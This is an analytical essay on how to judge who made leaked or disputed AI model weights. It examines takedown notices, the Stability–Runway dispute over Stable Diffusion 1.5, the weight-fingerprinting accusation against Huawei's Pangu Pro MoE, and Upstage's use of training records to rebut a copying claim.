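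A developer can be wrong about whether copyright protects its weights and still be right that it trained them, so this uncertainty matters less for attribution than it might seem. A similar question arose in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, as *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported. Anthropic sent takedown notices. But Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said that Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of the team's code, and the US Copyright Office's position is that prompts alone do not make a person the author of an AI system's output. *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) therefore asked whether Anthropic had any copyright to enforce. Its author disagrees with the Copyright Office and says it is unclear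 whether AI wrote all 512,000 lines. There was no doubt that the code came from Anthropic, because the company had published it by accident and admitted the mistake.

This legal uncertainty affects how readily companies send notices. Section 512(f) punishes only knowing misrepresentation, and while the law is unsettled, a developer can hardly know that its claim to own its weights is false. It therefore risks little by sending a notice over a model it did train. The greater risk may be a lawsuit. If the uploader files a counter-notice, the developer has to sue or see the files return, and losing the suit could establish that copyright protects none of its models. A cautious legal department might say nothing, which is another reason the absence of a notice is weak evidence of who made the model.

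### Stability AI and Runway both claim a model

In October 2022 Runway, which makes AI tools for creative work, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from written descriptions, and the public associated it mainly with another company, Stability AI. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the new version down.

A Hugging Face employee announced the request in a public thread on the model's page, writing that Stability had called the model "a leak of their IP" (julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*). Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and did not know what agreements the two companies had, so it flagged the model as disputed and asked both to explain themselves, in public if possible. Nothing suggests that Stability had made a sworn statement by then.

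Runway's chief executive, signing as Cris, replied in the thread. He called version 1.5 a continuation of research that Runway had created and published. He named Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich as the model's developers, and cited the licence. He denied any breach of intellectual property and ended, "we thank Stability AI for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

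| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Research and code | Esser of Runway and Rombach of LMU Munich, according to Runway |
| Training | Runway described 1.5 as a continuation of its own work, but did not say who ran the final training |
| Computing power | Stability, as a donation, according to Runway |
| Publication of version 1.5 | Runway |
| Demand for removal | Stability, which later withdrew it |

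Somebody who saw only Stability's request might have concluded that Stability had made the model and that Runway had taken it. If Runway's account is accurate, that would have been wrong, since one of the model's two named developers worked for Runway and the other for a university. Stability had provided essential and expensive computing power, which is not the same as designing or training a model. Providing it might still have given Stability rights, depending on what the parties had agreed.

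Runway's account needs the same caution, because Runway was a party to the dispute. The word "donation" suited Runway, since a donor usually gets no rights in return, whereas a business partner might. One user in the thread asserted that Stability had contributed the most to the training. Runway's statement was still more informative than Stability's. It named people, a paper and a licence that outsiders could look up, and anyone involved could have contradicted it. Stability gave no grounds for its claim in the thread, even though Hugging Face had asked for them.

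Runway's mention of the licence led users to argue about whether anyone could leak Stable Diffusion at all. One quoted the published licence, which lets anyone distribute the model and its derivatives, and counts even a model distilled from Stable Diffusion as a derivative. He concluded that nobody could steal version 1.5, because it was made by further training an earlier version that anyone could share. That conclusion goes too far, because permission to distribute a derived model does not oblige its maker to publish it, and a separate contract could have required Runway to wait. The licence made Runway's position more plausible, but it could not show what the two companies had promised each other.

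The withdrawal does not settle who was right. Stability may have found that it had no claim, or decided that enforcing one was not worth the bad publicity. Users suspected that Stability had been holding the model back over worries about misuse. If so, calling the model a leak was a way to control when it was released. Others objected mainly to Runway's use of the name Stable Diffusion, which would be a trademark complaint rather than a copyright one.

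The companies disagreed about who had the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5, a question that depended on their agreements. Examining the weights would not have done much to settle it. A comparison with earlier public versions could have confirmed that 1.5 descended from them, but Runway itself said that it did.

### The precedent of Diebold's leaked emails

The best-known ruling on takedown demands over leaked material is Judge Jeremy Fogel's in *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004). According to the ruling, unknown people obtained an archive of internal emails from Diebold, a maker of voting machines, in early 2003 and put it online. Some of the emails contained evidence that employees had acknowledged problems with the machines. Two Swarthmore College students posted copies, and the online newspaper IndyMedia linked to the archive in an article criticising Diebold. Diebold wrote to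 many internet providers under section 512, including some that only supplied IndyMedia's connection. Swarthmore made the students remove the emails, and Diebold never sued anyone for infringement.

The students and one of the providers sued Diebold instead, and the judge held that it had knowingly misrepresented that they were infringing its copyright. Diebold was the first company held liable under section 512(f), according to *Voting Machine Company Liable for Damages, Costs in Landmark Ruling*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped bring the case. Under the test as Vondran (2026) summarises it in *DMCA 512(f) bad faith case law*, a sender may be liable if the use was so clearly fair that no reasonable copyright owner acting in good faith could have thought it infringing. The damages were small; the plaintiffs had asked for $5,185.50 plus their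 lawyers' fees.

Diebold misrepresented the law in its demands but was right about where the emails came from. In court the company argued that the archive contained its trade secrets and its employees' home addresses, and neither side disputed that the emails were internal. By trying to suppress the archive, Diebold helped confirm that it was genuine. Similarly, if a developer demanded the removal of an article that quoted a few lines from a leaked model's settings file, the demand might be unlawful, because quoting so little is probably fair use, but it would still be good evidence that the file was real.

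Such evidence applies to the archive as a whole, not to each item in it. Diebold would have sent the same letters even if someone had added a forged email to the real ones. Similarly, a notice about a repository that contains weights, code and documents doesn't show which of those files the developer made.

### Notices that reach too many repositories

Takedown notices can remove far more than the material at issue, as those over Claude Code did. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to the tool with a file from which anyone could reconstruct its source code, and users quickly put copies on GitHub. The leak did not include model weights. Anthropic complained about one repository and its forks. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories under the same rule for large networks of repositories that it had applied to LLaMA.

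Many of the repositories that GitHub disabled held no leaked code. Anthropic had a long-standing public Claude Code repository that it allowed people to fork, and developers who had done so began to receive notices. One had changed only a set of instructions for the tool, and another's fork contained only instructions, examples and documentation. Cherny replied that this "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*), about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

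The Decoder's early article *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, relying on a Wall Street Journal report, wrongly treated the disabled repositories as copies and adaptations of the leaked code. Readers could make the same mistake about the 403 repositories in the LLaMA case. OpSec named one of them, and GitHub disabled the other 402 because the notice's writer believed that most were similar. They may all have been faithful copies of the download tool, but the notice is not good evidence that any particular one was.

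To prevent this kind of error, GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that it would stop disabling forks automatically and would act only against those that a notice explicitly included. The rule for networks of more than a hundred repositories is an exception, and it can greatly increase the number of repositories affected. Anthropic sent two notices in March 2025. Under the exception, GitHub (2025) applied one to 438 repositories. For the other, Anthropic had identified every known fork, and GitHub disabled 15 repositories. Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 notices in 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice.

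An overbroad notice is no reason to doubt that the sender made the leaked material, and Anthropic had already admitted the code was its own. But a researcher who used takedowns to trace copies, labelling every disabled repository as containing LLaMA or every disabled fork as stolen Claude Code, would probably make many false accusations. It is safer to start with the repository the sender named and then inspect each fork separately.

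### Public logs of notices

Takedowns usually happen out of public view, as GitHub acknowledged in 2014, but public logs preserve some of them as evidence. GitHub posts the notices, counter-notices and retractions it receives, after removing personal information, and links to the notice in place of the removed material. Other people keep copies of the whole log, so a company would find it hard to make a notice disappear. Outsiders can read OpSec's letter in the log and see that little of it was sworn.

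The log is good evidence of what GitHub received and when, but weaker evidence of who sent it. GitHub removes signers' names and says it leaves the merits of a claim to the parties. An impostor willing to commit perjury might get a notice published in a developer's name. The developer would probably object once it found out, so a notice deserves more weight if the company has acknowledged it or has left it in place after the press reported it. Anthropic's notices clearly meet this standard because Cherny discussed them in public.

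Hugging Face keeps its own log, *takedown-notices*, which is potentially more useful for disputes about weights because the site hosts so many models. By about mid-2024 the log had an index and folders for each year since 2022, with files labelled for the New York Times and Stability AI, among others. Lumen, a research database that began at Harvard, collects removal demands from many websites, so an investigator can search it for a developer's name without knowing where the files appeared. Lumen depends largely on companies choosing to send it the demands they receive.

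A developer may have asked for a model's removal even if no notice appears in these logs. It may have written to a website that doesn't publish the requests it receives, or made an informal request that never became a notice. Stability's complaint about Runway began as an informal request, and the public learned of it because a Hugging Face employee posted it on the model's page.

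## Huawei denies that Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips, of building Pangu Pro MoE, a model it had just published as its own, from a smaller Qwen model by its rival Alibaba. Huawei denied this a day later but released no evidence. The weights of both models were public, so outsiders could check the accusation themselves, but the dispute is still open.

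Huawei had published the model's 72 billion weights on 30 June. *Pangu Pro MoE*, by Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The alleged parent, Qwen2.5-14B, is a dense model, which uses all of its roughly 14 billion weights for every token. A developer can turn a dense model into a larger mixture-of-experts model by copying its weights into the new structure and training further, a process called upcycling. Upcycling is a legitimate shortcut if the developer discloses it and follows the licence, but Huawei had presented Pangu Pro MoE as its own work.

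### How HonestAGI compared the two models

The accusation came in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper that a group calling itself HonestAGI posted on GitHub on 4 July. The paper lists six names but no employer or university. Zhang (2025) reported in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

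Their method uses the attention matrices. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention component that controls how much each token affects the others. Its weights form four large grids of numbers, the query, key, value and output matrices. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Take the query matrix in each layer and calculate the standard deviation of its weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average.
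2. Arrange the results from the first layer to the last, giving a curve with one point per layer.
3. Normalise the curve by subtracting its average and dividing by its own standard deviation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves. A value of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.
5. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices, and average the four correlations.

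Suppose a model with four layers has standard deviations of 0.020, 0.022, 0.026 and 0.024. The normalised curve is about −1.34, −0.45, 1.34 and 0.45. A second model with weights twice as large has the same normalised curve, so the correlation between the two curves is 1. Multiplying all of a copied model's weights by a constant, or shuffling the weights within a matrix, would not hide the copying, because neither changes the shape of the curve. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to fit.

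Yoon and colleagues reported these results:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, query matrices | 0.867 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, key matrices | 0.928 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, value matrices | 0.939 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, output matrices | 0.973 |
| Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, average | 0.927 |
| Most pairs among twelve models | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pairs within the Qwen family | 0.4 to 0.9 |

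They also applied the method to models with a known parent. Llama-3.1-70B and a version that Nvidia had trained further had almost identical curves. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own small dense models, had curves similar to that model's. Finally, the group compared the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately after the attention step. These were also very similar in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, as would be expected from upcycling, but differed substantially between Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model.

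The group went well beyond this evidence when it accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct". Comparing weights cannot show what anyone knew. The paper was also careless in places, giving the size of Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

### Why the score needs a background range

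A correlation of 0.927 is strong evidence only if unrelated models rarely score as high. The method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number, and each curve has only a few dozen points. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values. Any two curves that climb fairly steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly, whatever the reason for the climb. Two models from different companies with similar designs and training methods might therefore have similar curves without sharing any weights.

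The range of 0.3 to 0.7 is supposed to deal with this problem, but it came from HonestAGI itself. Of the 14 models the group lists for its experiments, nine are Qwen models, three belong to the Llama family, and the other two are Pangu and OLMoE, so the range depends on very few independent developers. It also covers most pairs of models, including related ones, although people have since quoted it as the range for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir did so in 2026 when they observed that people had argued over the figure of 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with a baseline. They took the range from HonestAGI's paper, so it isn't a second measurement.

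The scores within the Qwen family support the accusation better than the comparison with 0.3 to 0.7 does. Most Qwen models resembled each other less than Pangu resembled Qwen2.5-14B. If Huawei had only imitated Alibaba's methods, it is hard to see why its model would match one of Alibaba's more closely than Alibaba's own models usually match each other. However, some scores within the family reached about 0.9, so models from one developer that are not copies of each other can score only slightly below Pangu.

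### What later tests found

Other researchers have since tested HonestAGI's method on larger collections of models, with mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that the method correctly classified 99.6% of cases on a public benchmark of derived and unrelated models.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, gave HonestAGI's method a harder test with three kinds of model pairs: pairs with independent origins, pairs of different sizes from the same series, and pairs derived from one base model. Pairs with a common base received almost perfect scores, typically 0.999 or 1.000. But the scores of independent pairs overlapped substantially with those of same-series pairs, even with a threshold of 0.92. That threshold is not directly comparable with Pangu's 0.927 because Chen and colleagues rescaled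 their scores to run from 0 to 1. Still, some models with no common origin scored about as high as models from a single series, which undermines HonestAGI's confident interpretation of its own score range.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that is close to the method they criticise. They take the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights, which is nearly proportional to the standard deviation if the weights average close to zero. However, they include the feed-forward matrices as well as attention, and their scores clearly separated the independent pairs from the same-series pairs. The spread of weights across layers therefore seems to carry information about a model's origin, but the attention matrices alone may not provide enough. Such scores also reflect a shared approach to training. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which share a developer and some design choices but differ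 in architecture and training text, averaged an intermediate 0.479 on the new measure.

Zhang and Goldstein's own method is better suited to testing for copying. It compares the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. A derived model largely keeps its parent's arrangement of these numbers. The method finds the best alignment between the two models' embeddings for the tokens they share, then calculates how likely so close an alignment would be by chance.

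Pangu's tokenizer divides text into tokens differently from Qwen's, and HonestAGI guessed that Huawei had given the unmatched tokens new random embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein tried a more drastic change on a small Qwen model. They threw away all its embeddings, switched it to another tokenizer and trained it further. Their test found no significant match with the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but after 4.8 billion it matched all 896 positions correctly, with a probability of chance agreement below one in 10 to the power of 11,000. Changing the tokenizer therefore probably would not have hidden a copied model for long.

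They also trained four small models using two random initializations and two collections of text. Only models with the same initialization matched. Models trained on the same text from different initializations developed some similar attention patterns, but their weights did not match significantly. Huawei and Alibaba may well have trained on much of the same public text, which is another reason to be cautious about evidence from attention matrices alone.

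Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models, but they list it among "models of unclear origin" and draw no conclusion about it in their discussion. They add that they did not design the method for direct accusations. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues say whether Pangu came from Qwen2.5-14B.

### What Huawei denied

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, replied on 5 July. BiaNews' *Suspected of "plagiarizing" Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Huawei Pangu team responds officially* (2025) translates the lab as saying that it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and that the model was "not based on incremental training of models from other vendors". The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, a Reuters story, adds that the lab claimed "key innovations in architecture design and technical features".

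Incremental training means continuing to train an existing model. In its ordinary sense, the term includes upcycling Qwen2.5-14B and training the result on more text. Huawei's denial therefore addresses the accusation directly and is false if the accusation is true.

But the denial is narrower than some of the press coverage suggested. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that Huawei said it had trained the model "from scratch", but that phrase does not appear in BiaNews's closer translation. If Huawei had expanded one of its own earlier models, it could truthfully deny having used another vendor's model, but it would not have started from scratch. The denial also does not rule out distillation.

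The other claims do little to answer the accusation. Huawei could have copied the model's starting weights from Alibaba and then trained it on Ascend chips for months. It could also have invented a new way of grouping the experts and then filled them with Qwen's weights. The lab did not explain the high correlation, and did not say which weights the training started from or when it began.

### The Qwen copyright notices

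HonestAGI also pointed to Huawei's published code, which contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) quotes the statement in which the lab conceded that some basic components drew on "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs". The lab said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright clearly.

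The notices show that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not that it reused the weights. The code runs models of a certain design, and a developer can use it with entirely new weights. Open-source licences commonly require anyone who reuses code to keep its copyright notice, so the notices would also be there if Huawei was following the rules. A company trying to hide a copied model would have had good reason to delete them.

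The notices still count slightly in favour of the accusation. A team that had upcycled Qwen would very probably have used Qwen's code (say, with probability 0.8), while a team that trained its own weights might have borrowed the code to save time (say, with probability 0.4). These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 2. Huawei's concession adds no further evidence, because anyone could already read the notices. It also doesn't make the rest of the statement more credible, because Huawei had little to lose by admitting what everyone could see.

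### An anonymous account from inside the lab

On 6 July someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team published an account titled *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"). The author alleged that a rival team within Noah's Ark Lab had made Pangu Pro MoE by continuing to train Qwen2.5-14B, while telling colleagues that it had expanded a 7-billion-weight model of its own. The author said the new model had caught up with an established Pangu model in internal tests after only a few days of training. The author had also heard from colleagues that the team then tried to remove traces of Qwen, partly by training on deliberately bad data.

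The author also alleged that an earlier Pangu model with 135 billion weights came from Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, and that a model with 718 billion weights came from DeepSeek-V3. But the author insisted that other Huawei teams had trained one model of each size from scratch on Ascend chips.

Many details, such as the names of managers and the arrangements for working weekends in Suzhou, suggest that the author knew the lab, but they don't show that the author had seen the training records. The author admitted that part of the account came from colleagues, and provided no internal documents, citing a fear of being caught. The author also clearly resented the other team for taking credit for colleagues' work. If the account is genuine, the author risked a job by publishing it and admitted to signing misleading reports. But anonymity reduced that risk, and a hoaxer would have risked almost nothing.

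The account is not fully independent of HonestAGI's paper either. The press had already named Qwen2.5-14B as the suspected parent by the time the account appeared, so its author naming the same model adds little evidence. The author also conceded that HonestAGI's analysis might not be strong enough. The claim that traces were washed out is convenient too, because it would explain a weak match as easily as a strong one.

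The allegation about the 135-billion-weight model is easier to check. The author wrote that the original version had 107 layers and that its replacement had only 82, still used the name Qwen in its code, and had been supplied by Huawei to outside customers. Any customer that kept a copy could count the layers and compare the weights with those Alibaba had published for Qwen1.5-110B. A match would make the author much more credible, though it would not prove the claim about Pangu Pro MoE.

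### The deleted paper and Alibaba's silence

HonestAGI's paper soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The Decoder did not say who had deleted the paper. The group may have lost confidence in its results, but it may equally have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect its members' identities. If Huawei had forced the removal with a copyright notice, GitHub would normally have published the notice. The deletion is therefore weak evidence either way, and anyone can still repeat the calculations, which need only the two models' public weights.

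Alibaba had not commented by 7 July, according to Zhang's report on the denial. Its silence is also hard to interpret. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for others to use, so it may have had little to gain from a dispute with Huawei even if the accusation was true. Unlike outsiders, Alibaba had a record of the order in which it had fed text to Qwen, so it could have run the test of Kuditipudi and colleagues on Pangu. A clear result would have been strong evidence of copying, but heavy retraining might have made the result less clear.

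### How much the denial is worth

Huawei had a strong motive to deny the accusation whether or not it was true. US export restrictions had made it harder for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips, and Huawei was trying to show that models trained on its own Ascend chips could compete with the best in the world. It had published Pangu partly to attract developers to those chips. If the model had inherited most of its ability from Qwen, its test scores would have been weak evidence that Ascend chips could train a strong model from scratch. Admitting the accusation would also have forced Huawei to withdraw its account of how it had made the model.

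The denial is stronger on specificity and knowledge. Huawei denied a particular act, and the lab that issued the statement was in a position to know, since one day was enough time to look up which weights a training run had started from. However, the lab was vouching for its own work, and the press reports mention no outside examiner. The anonymous author also alleged that the team behind Pangu Pro MoE had escaped the company's usual rules on tracing where models came from. If so, the people who wrote the statement may have relied on the team's word.

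A lie would have carried some risk, since anyone could examine the published weights. But Huawei had already taken most of that risk on 30 June, when it released the model as its own. Repeating the claim in a press statement, which was not under oath, added less risk.

Suppose the weights and code led an investigator to put the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the accusation, and that Huawei would have issued such a denial with probability 0.8 if the accusation was true and 0.95 if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.84, so the denial lowers the probability that Pangu came from Qwen from 67% to 63%. These figures are invented, but the effect would be small on any assumptions that account for Huawei's motive to deny the accusation even if it was true.

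Huawei could have made its denial far more persuasive by releasing training records, as the Korean company Upstage did when it faced a similar accusation some months later. The simplest record to release would have been the start of the training log. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, starts near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or about 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. A model that began with Qwen's weights might also start with a high loss because of the new tokenizer, but its loss would fall much faster. Early checkpoints would have been better evidence, since a dishonest company could invent a log. If Huawei had started from Qwen, those checkpoints should resemble Qwen even more closely than the finished model does, and outsiders could have tested whether they did.

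The random seed, a short number from which a program generates a model's starting weights, might have been even more convincing. Zhang and Goldstein found that their test could recognise models with the same random start even after training on different text. If Huawei had published its seed and the program, anyone could have regenerated the starting weights and checked whether Pangu still matched them. A forger could hardly find a seed that fit a finished model, because an accidental match is far too unlikely. Publishing the seed would have revealed nothing about Huawei's training data. The test would have failed if Huawei had not kept the seed, or if the match had not survived trillions of tokens of training, but the early checkpoints would still have been available.

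Huawei does not appear to have released any of these records. This counts only slightly against it, because companies rarely publish such material and Huawei may have hoped that the story would fade. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* brought up the accusation again when Wang Yunhe, the director of Noah's Ark Lab, left Huawei in March 2026. He reportedly left to found an AI agent company, and his departure is not evidence about where the weights came from.

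The accusation is plausible but unproven. The similarity between the two models is unusual enough to need an explanation, and Huawei has not given one. But HonestAGI chose the comparison models itself, later work found that some independently trained models score as high by its method as models from the same series, and the only witness is anonymous. Huawei's denial barely changes how likely the accusation is to be true. A published comparison of the two models' individual weights, with a proper set of unrelated models as controls, could come close to settling whether Huawei started from Qwen2.5-14B, and it could be done without Huawei's permission.

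## Upstage answers an accusation with training records

Huawei denied copying Qwen without releasing any training records. Six months later, the Korean start-up Upstage faced a similar accusation and showed its training records to an audience the next day. Its accuser soon apologised. Few developers have supported a denial so thoroughly, although the published weights probably did more to clear the company than the records did.

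On 30 December 2025 Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 102 billion weights that it had built for a government programme. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, which was published by the Chinese company Zhipu. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters, a small set of weights that adjust the scale of signals inside a model.

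Upstage held a public session in Seoul on the afternoon of 2 January. DigitalToday reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and that about 2,000 at a time watched on YouTube. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, presented training logs and checkpoints, said his company had trained the model from scratch, and demanded an apology. Ko deleted his report. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* describes a later post in which he made the narrower claim that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code without crediting it. He then apologised, on 2 January according to one press account and 3 January according to another.

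### Why the government cared about the starting weights

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT had set up the programme to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. It gave five teams access to expensive GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. SemiAnalysis reported that two winners would receive further support in 2027. According to DigitalToday, the ministry's guidance required a domestic model designed and trained from scratch by the team, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Teams could borrow ideas from a published design, but not weights that someone else had trained.

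A company could therefore have built a lawful and useful product from GLM-4.5-Air and still broken the programme's rules. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thought the rule required the wrong thing. In his view, Korea needed the right to modify and run its models independently, which a team could have without training from scratch.

On 15 January, the ministry disqualified a much larger company, Naver Cloud, under the rule, although its benchmark results were good enough to advance. Naver had used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen, components that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. Lee (2026), in *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?*, reported that Naver admitted this after an outside analysis found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between its image encoder and Alibaba's.

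Upstage thus had a strong motive to deny the accusation even if it was true. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to KoreaTechDesk. But it knew the ministry's evaluators would examine its work within two weeks, so a lie was far more likely to be discovered than one told only to journalists.

### How unrelated LayerNorm weights score 96%

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 in both Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air. Before each main step in a layer, a normalisation component brings the list into a standard range, then multiplies each number by its own learned multiplier, called a LayerNorm parameter. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a later analysis that corrected Ko's, explains that these parameters usually start at about 1 and remain mostly positive after training.

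Ko compared them using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other.

Suppose two lists are independent, and the numbers in each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2:

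- The average product of two paired numbers is 1 × 1 = 1.
- The average square of a number in either list is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04.
- The expected cosine similarity is therefore about 1 ÷ 1.04, or 0.96.

The lists (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2) and (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2), which both have this mean and standard deviation, show the effect. Their products add up to 4.00 and the squares in each list add up to 4.16, so their cosine similarity is 0.96. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every number changes the products to 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04. These add up to zero, so the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity after this subtraction, is 0. The cosine similarity is high before the subtraction only because all the numbers are close to 1.

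More generally, two independent lists score about 1 ÷ (1 + v²) if the standard deviation of each is a fraction v of its mean. They would score Ko's 96.8% if v were 18%. Kim made the same point at the session by comparing Ko's method to opening two English dictionaries and remarking on how similar they are.

The measure is much more informative for ordinary weights, which are negative about as often as they are positive. For unrelated models, the products then mostly cancel out, so the score is close to zero. An image encoder consists mainly of such weights, so the 99.51% match in Naver's case was strong evidence of copying.

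### The comparisons that undid the accusation

Upstage recalculated the similarity as a Pearson correlation and reported that the patterns did not match. Kevin Ko, a researcher at the Korean internet company Kakao, also concluded that Solar Open did not come from GLM. Sionic's own corrected analysis has the most useful controls and includes the code to repeat them. Sionic added INTELLECT-3, which others had openly derived from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft had developed separately.

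| Pair of models | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Separate developers | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Separate developers | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open was closer to Microsoft's model by Ko's original measure than to the model he had accused Upstage of copying. The correlations are also about as small as chance would produce, since the correlation between two independent lists of 4,096 numbers typically differs from zero by about 1 ÷ √4,096, or 0.016.

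Sionic then compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had inserted or removed layers. Matching layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 and mismatched layers 0.940, and the correlations were close to zero throughout. These detailed figures need some caution because two of them conflict. Sionic put the cosine similarity in layer 27 at 0.99, but a layer that far above the average would make the standard deviation across the matching layers larger than the 0.0012 Sionic reported. The error does not support the accusation, since the conclusion depends on the correlations.

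A correlation near zero is good evidence that Upstage did not simply fine-tune GLM and rename it, as Ko alleged, but weaker evidence against a disguised copy. Someone could shuffle the 4,096 positions in the same way throughout a model, which would destroy the correlation without changing the model's answers. Shuffling alone would not explain why Solar Open's multipliers averaged 0.3 to 0.4 while GLM's averaged about 1, because it leaves the average unchanged. But a copier could also rescale the multipliers and compensate in other weights. Sionic concluded that LayerNorm parameters are not enough to determine whether one model came from another, and recommended methods that use more of the model.

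Kim made one poor argument in reply. He said that the disputed parameters were only 0.0004% of Solar Open, and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models. The 0.0004% figure is correct, since two sets of 4,096 multipliers in each of 48 layers make 393,216 of the model's 102.6 billion parameters. But Ko had not compared the rest of the model, so his analysis could not show that it was different. A small share of the parameters can also be useful evidence, because these same parameters were enough to identify INTELLECT-3's parent. KoreaTechDesk then misreported Kim's point, saying that 0.0004% of the parameters matched GLM's.

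Kim also observed that Solar Open's vocabulary shared only about 80,000 of its 196,000 tokens (41%) with the other model's, whereas related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This supports his claim that Upstage built its own tokenizer. It is weaker evidence about the origin of the weights, since someone who copies a model's weights can replace its tokenizer.

### What training records can prove

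The simplest record Upstage showed was its loss curve. According to KoreaTechDesk, the loss started high and fell gradually, while the model's score on the MMLU exam rose. Training from random weights should look like this. An untrained Solar Open, with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, would have had a loss of about 12.2 and scored about 25% on MMLU by guessing among four options.

Upstage later published a related curve in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026). Solar Open needed about 10.7 trillion tokens of training to match the base version of GLM-4.5 on English tests, and 17.8 trillion on Korean ones. Such slow improvement would be strange for a model that began as GLM, although a dishonest company could make up such a curve.

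Early checkpoints are much harder to fake, since they have to lead step by step from random numbers to the published model. A forger could mix random numbers with the finished weights in varying proportions, but anyone who ran the mixtures would discover that most of them barely work as language models. A more practical method would be to train a model from scratch for a few weeks, switch to copied weights and present the two as a single run. An examiner could catch this by comparing consecutive checkpoints, since nearly all the weights would change at the switch.

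Upstage had logged each run's settings with Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking AI experiments. Weights & Biases' *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model* describes the records as time-stamped and verifiable. Weights & Biases was advertising its own product, but time stamps on another firm's servers do make it harder to invent a history after an accusation. They do not prove that the training took place as described, because such a service stores whatever numbers its customer's software sends.

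A developer can also easily show logs selectively. It may carry out hundreds of runs, and an audience that sees one that started from random weights cannot tell whether the released model came from a different run. The records become convincing only when someone connects them to the published weights, for example by checking that the last checkpoint in the log is identical to the released file.

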